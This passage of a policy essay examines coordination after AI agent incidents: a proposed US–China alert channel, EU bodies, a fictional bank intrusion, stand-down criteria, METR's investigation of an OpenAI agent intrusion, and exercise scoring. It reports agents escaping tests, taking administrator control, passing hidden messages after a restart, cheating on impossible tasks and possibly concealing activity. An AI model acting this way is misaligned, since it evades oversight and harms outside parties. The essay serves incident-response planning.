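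The Europeans at least had their own instruments, but a bank's records may not identify an intruder, so learning about an AI incident depends even more on honest reporting from its source. The International Health Regulations partly address this problem by letting WHO take up unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to verify them within 24 hours. An AI body with this power could have asked developers about the Hugging Face intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

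Countries also use 35 indicators to report each year on their ability to detect and handle health emergencies. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar reporting for AI, because an assessor cannot find out during an incident whether a foreign government has engineers who can respond.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large US delegation went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. In November 2024, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alarm over Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model, revived the idea of a channel in May 2026.

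The US and China announced the channel for AI incidents in late September. They also announced a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes official statements that use different terms, with the White House referring to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents". According to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026), the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify a call or what each side would disclose.

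The alert channel between the US and China was still unfinished in mid-November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as "proposed".

Presidents Trump and Xi met in China later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Mint did not report that the incident channel had opened, and neither government appears to have announced using it.

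Experts differ on which incidents the channel should be used for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that a likely trigger would be an agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

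The three triggers can work together if the channel has levels, like those for activating a coalition. Technical staff could consult each other about unauthorised access, senior officials could join when a hospital or power supply is at risk, and only the most serious cases would go to the leaders. Most of the chances to prevent harm would come at the lowest level, but staff might have nobody to call when a case got worse if there were no higher levels.

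Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs its own companies to report serious incidents. The US government relies largely on political pressure to get those reports. Even with a working channel, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't found, as happened when Australia waited a long time to hear about its health portal.

### Europe, the AI institutes and China's own plans

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from developers of the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models by demanding information, evaluating a model, requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and imposing fines. These powers make the Office a useful contact when a model on the European market causes harm, but it is a regulator, not an emergency team. A separate network, EU-CyCLONe,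 coordinates the response when a cyber incident affects two or more EU countries. Gomez and colleagues note that Europe's cyber and financial rules organise cooperation within the EU but not with countries outside it, so Norland could not use them to find out whom to call.

The national AI institutes also have an international network, which began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. It concentrates on the science of testing and measuring AI. Its staff could help a foreign counterpart understand a model's behaviour, but the network has no general duty to respond to emergencies.

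China added AI safety to its national emergency planning when it revised its overall plan in early 2025. Its cybersecurity reporting rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report relatively serious incidents within an hour, a shorter deadline than most. The Chinese government may therefore learn quickly about an AI agent that damages a Chinese power company. However, the hour starts only when the incident is discovered, as with most reporting deadlines, and a report to the Chinese government does not oblige it to tell the US government. The rules also cover only cybersecurity, so they might not apply to a harmful action that involved no break-in.

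### Warning a rival without helping it

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has argued for preparing crisis protocols in advance and keeping back-channels between experts open. The failed talks in Switzerland support the argument for preparation. If the two governments had to agree on what counts as an incident while an agent was spreading, the discussion could turn to export controls again.

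The main worry is that an early warning exposes a weakness. If Norland tells Meria how Alder's agent escaped, Meria's hackers could use the same flaw before anyone fixes it. The warning also reveals what Alder's models can do and how poorly Alder controls them. Meria may also doubt that the warning is honest. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to restrict a capability.

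Silence is risky too, because the other country may discover the agent and mistake it for an attack. Some invented figures show how Norland might compare the risks:

- A warning that explains the flaw has a 10% chance of leading Meria to exploit it, which would cost Norland $200 million. The expected cost is $20 million.
- Silence has a 2% chance of leading Meria to retaliate by mistake, which would cost Norland $2 billion. The expected cost is $40 million.

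If Meria would believe the warning, Norland should send it even if it cares only about itself. With a 0.5% chance of retaliation, silence would cost $10 million on average, and Norland would do better to say nothing than to explain the flaw. But a warning that left out the flaw might reduce the chance of exploitation to 1%, at an expected cost of $2 million. Sending that shorter warning is the best choice in both cases, so the governments should agree on a format for it beforehand. It might read:

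> **Norland to Meria, message 1, 14:40 UTC.** An AI agent that a company in Norland was testing appears to have entered a Merian bank's payment system at about 11:50 UTC. Our government did not order this. The company has stopped the agent and contacted the bank, but a program may still be running. We attach signs that other banks can look for. Please tell us if you find them. We will send the next update at 16:40 UTC.

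Like Alder's first message to the bank, this one leaves out how the agent escaped. Meria cannot easily verify the claim that Norland's government was not involved, and a hostile state could send the same message to cover a real attack. Meria should therefore search its banks' systems immediately but keep investigating who was responsible.

Experts who already know each other could help at this point. An engineer in Meria could ask a trusted counterpart whether the explanation is technically plausible, and get an answer before the diplomats have arranged a call. These conversations could also continue when official relations are bad. But the experts cannot make commitments for their governments, and one who reveals a classified detail may go to prison. Conflicting unofficial accounts could also make suspicion worse. Governments should therefore tell their experts in advance which subjects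 they may discuss, and ask them to pass anything urgent to the official contact the same day.

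## Standing down, investigating and rehearsing

Each organisation decides when to restart its own systems, but the coalition decides when to end the joint response. If it stands down too early, it may have to reassemble while the harm spreads again, but staying active indefinitely exhausts the people it will need for the next incident. The investigation and the recovery of losses can continue for months after the joint response ends.

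### Declaring the danger past

The coordinator should declare the end of the joint response, based on evidence from the core members. In the fictional bank case, Alder would like to announce an early end, while the bank may want to keep everyone working until it has recovered its money. A member that objects should name a remaining danger or a missing fact, as it would for any other decision.

A quiet period is good evidence only if a surviving danger would have shown itself by then. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a copy of the agent's program has survived, and that a surviving copy would act at random, once every 12 hours on average. After *t* quiet hours, the chance that a copy survives is:

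0.2e^(−*t*/12) / (0.2e^(−*t*/12) + 0.8)

The chance that a copy remains is about 3% after 24 quiet hours and below 0.5% after 48. But if the copy is waiting for the payment run at the end of the month, we would expect two quiet days anyway, so the chance is still 20%. The coalition relied too much on quiet at hour 2, when it took the pause in false payments to mean that they had ended.

The World Health Organization normally waits 42 days after the last Ebola case has recovered or been buried before it declares an outbreak over, which is twice the longest time the infection usually takes to cause symptoms. Nobody knows the equivalent waiting period for a computer program until someone has read the code. The bank coalition could therefore end its full response after the next evening payment run and keep the case on watch until the end of the month.

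### What to show before restarting

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA sets conditions for restarting AI agents. According to the National Law Review, developers should rebuild from verified copies and check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

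OpenAI's restart in July shows why the replay matters. After agents gained administrator control of an internal software service, OpenAI paused some tests, switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. METR found that agents were using the new copy to pass messages by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. They needed only the basic permissions for installing software, so fixing the flaw that had given them administrator control did not stop them. Replaying the June activity might have revealed this, because agents had also used the old copy to pass messages. But people can replay only behaviour they have noticed, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand the message channel.

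The developer's leaders decide whether to accept the remaining risk, but the bank may bear much of it. Alder should therefore show its evidence to the bank and an outside evaluator before restarting, and answer their objections in the shared record. If the answers did not convince the bank, it could keep its manual payment checks, though it would have no veto over Alder's systems.

The bank also needs its own conditions for returning to automatic payments. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder advised that companies replay an incident against their own alerts and review every permission before they turn an agent back on. The bank never chose to use Alder's agent, but it can run the same replay before it restarts automatic payments.

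### Evidence and duties that outlast the response

Cleaning up after an incident can destroy evidence. When OpenAI switched to the fresh copy on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left on the old one. METR later saw only one transcript from before the switch. Saving the old messages first would have given investigators a record of how the agents had learned to cooperate.

The October guidance advises developers to preserve whatever model weights, test environments, logs and records of blocked actions an investigation needs. In a coalition, each member can keep its original records while the coordinator keeps the shared record and an index of who holds what. Members can also give the coordinator a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents. Normal deletion should resume only when the affected parties, investigators and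 authorities confirm they no longer need the records.

Affected parties may lose their evidence before they know they need it. TechRadar gave 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. If they kept logs for that long, the Philadelphia police would have had 18 days left to save their records when Anthropic found the false tip, but only nine when Anthropic told them. The Australian government would have had six days left after hearing from OpenAI.

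Lawyers may also restrict who sees the findings. The guidance does not mention legal privilege, but the National Law Review suggests putting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. If Alder did this for its whole investigation, the bank might never learn how the agent got in. Alder could instead keep its legal advice in a private document and share the facts in a separate one.

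Closing the case does not end Alder's duties to the people its agent harmed. The agencies want developers to notify even the parties whose systems an agent merely passed through. They also recommend sharing lessons with suppliers and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, publishing details as early as feasible. These recommendations are voluntary, so the closing record should turn them into tasks with names and dates:

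- Alder keeps a contact available and tells the bank if a later review changes the account of what happened.
- The receiving banks continue to trace any payments that are still missing.
- The bank tells affected customers how to claim for late payments.
- The cloud provider tells the other banks if it finds another copy of the program.

The record should also state that standing down does not settle anyone's claim for compensation.

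The Mitiga co-founder's criticism that the guidance overlooks victims is strongest at this stage. By his informal count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent activity between July and October, and about half of the cases reached an outside party. None of these parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. A developer can cancel its own credentials and declare itself finished while a victim is still looking for access keys, programs or settings that the agent left behind. A coalition can prevent this by keeping a case open until each affected party has finished its search or agreed to continue alone.

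### How METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI commissioned the main outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR carried it out. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the models had collaborated or concealed anything. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. METR says it had, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

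The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. Fortune had reported that the remit began on 7 July, but METR gives the formal start as 26 June, which would include the alert of 27 June. Nearly all the transcripts, however, date from 7 July or later.

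The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

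The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR reported that its analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. People checked what they could. The October guidance, published later, recommends that people verify key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family.

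The investigators found no agent that had successfully altered its logs afterwards, but they could not rule out that one had. They also did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They estimated that their records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

OpenAI had considerable control over publication. METR was free to outline the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had more than 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also said it had worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected its decisions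 during drafting. Readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

### A standing investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, works very differently.

| | METR and Redwood | NTSB, for an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by agreement | The board, under its own legal authority |
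| Who chooses the questions | The investigators and OpenAI | The board |
| Access | What OpenAI provides | Wreckage, records and witnesses, with the power to issue subpoenas |
| The company's part | Supplies data, comments on drafts, can remove information | Supplies technical experts and can propose findings, but does not write the analysis |
| Time to publication | 28 days after the agreement | About 30 days for preliminary facts; usually one to two years for a final report |
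| Follow-up | None required | The board issues recommendations, which the aviation regulator must answer but need not accept |

A standing investigator could examine the decisions that OpenAI excluded and compare incidents across several companies. Companies might speak more openly if an AI investigator had the NTSB's legal protection, which keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

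The comparison is limited because a plane crash is hard to hide and the law requires airliners to carry recorders. An AI investigator would need similar rules on reporting and logs, and would have to compete with developers for engineers. Compulsion could also make companies less willing to volunteer information. OpenAI twice invited METR back and supplied more data, whereas a company under a subpoena might hand over only what the order lists. Without compulsion, though, OpenAI could also have refused the return visits, and the investigators would have had to publish with a much poorer set of transcripts.

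The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. An AI investigator would need a firmer legal basis.

METR wants more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved and search training data for similar behaviour. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The two approaches complement each other, since invited investigators could publish early facts and a standing body could then choose which serious cases to examine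 fully.

### What the exercises tested

A coalition can discover some of its weaknesses before an incident by rehearsing. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) held the US government's first AI incident exercise with industry, a tabletop exercise in which participants talked through their response to an invented incident. CISA reported that more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. A second exercise in September, set in financial services, tested the draft of JCDC's AI playbook.

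In CISA's announcement the next day, the participants praised the first exercise. Several worked for companies that sell AI security products, and none offered a measurement. The playbook came out of the exercises, but its publication does not show that anyone responds faster or better because of it. One participant described the first exercise as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system, so the AI was the target. OpenAI's involvement is therefore weak evidence of how well it had prepared for its own agents attacking someone else.

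In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who took part in the exercise, supported it but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as a whole. A single group may include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and he found it hard to imagine one set of sharing rules for them all. He suggested asking what information each organisation lacks and why another would hesitate to provide it. Planners could turn that into a test by giving one participant a fact that another needs and recording whether the second participant receives it.

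Cyber Storm IX, in April 2024, was much larger but did not concern AI. More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations took part for three days from their usual workplaces. They included staff from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, a group of hackers exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly targeting food and agriculture. Participants carried out their own organisations' procedures, which tests more than a discussion does.

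CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports two findings that matter for an AI coalition. Many customers were surprised by how little their cloud providers could see of their data and workloads. In the bank case, a customer who expected the provider to see more might wait for it to find the program, while the provider waited to be asked. Participants also did not understand well how the government coordinates the response to a significant incident, even though the exercise included a simulated Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

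CISA gathered its evidence from observers, questionnaires and debriefings. These are good ways to find problems, but they cannot support its claim that the exercise strengthened participants' readiness. Supporting that claim would require comparable measurements of readiness before and after the exercise, and preferably a comparison with a similar group that did not take part.

The most recent AI exercises with a detailed published account are the seven two-hour games in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as government policymakers in a scenario where China exploited public anger about AI, first through propaganda and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond, and found serious gaps between federal and state officials. Because the games focused on national policy, they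 did not test whether a developer could reach a victim at night.

NDTV reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios the company runs its own preparedness exercises. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans a community on incident management that could hold tabletop exercises. No organisation appears to have published results from a joint exercise in which developers, victims and public bodies practised responding to an escaped agent.

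### A scorecard, with one exercise scored

Without agreed measures, a team can finish an exercise feeling better prepared but be unable to check whether it is. A security researcher quoted in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* compared such exercises to "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that partners agree on criteria first, because one team may count an alert as success while another expects containment. It also proposes timing each decision and checking whether information reached someone with the authority to act.

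A hypothetical exercise begins without warning at 6 a.m. on a Saturday. In the scenario, an agent belonging to Cedar, the small developer, has entered a payroll company's systems and changed the bank details of 300 hospital workers, who are due to be paid on Monday. The exercise designers have a private list of the ten organisations needed to put this right, including the coordinator. They have also planted five false statements in the evidence. Observers score the coalition against targets set beforehand.

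| Item | How to measure it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person with authority | From the first call until someone who can approve the necessary action answers, for each organisation called | All within 30 minutes | 6 of 7; median 11 minutes, slowest 95 |
| Time to a first shared picture | From activation until every core member present confirms reading the same sourced record | 60 minutes | 52 minutes |
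| Needed members present | Organisations on the designers' list that join within two hours | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Errors corrected | Planted errors that the coalition withdraws, telling everyone who relied on them | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Actions completed on schedule | Necessary actions that observers confirm by the designers' deadlines | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The coalition met one target out of five. The payroll company answered its phone in five minutes, but the person on duty could not suspend Monday's payments and needed another 90 minutes to find someone who could. Measuring only the time to the first answer would have missed this delay. Nobody had thought to call the two absent organisations, which were the maker of the payroll software and a second employer whose records the agent had also changed.

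Members found four of the five errors, but one correction does not count because it never reached the hospital's bank. Members also reported completing 17 actions on time, but the observers could confirm only 14. The designers set the deadlines because a coalition that chose its own could improve its score by allowing itself more time.

The most urgent problem is that nobody on duty at the payroll company could stop the payments, and averaging the five results would hide this. The company should give its duty manager that authority, and the coordinator should test it with an unannounced call the following month. A later exercise should use a different scenario of similar difficulty, since people who remember the first one will respond faster even if their procedures haven't improved.

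Even then, small changes in the score may be luck. If the coalition still had a 60% chance of correcting each of the five errors independently, it would correct at least four in about 34% of exercises. Moving from three to four would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. Call times are easier to test because the coordinator can make short, unannounced calls every month and collect dozens of results in a year without organising another full exercise.
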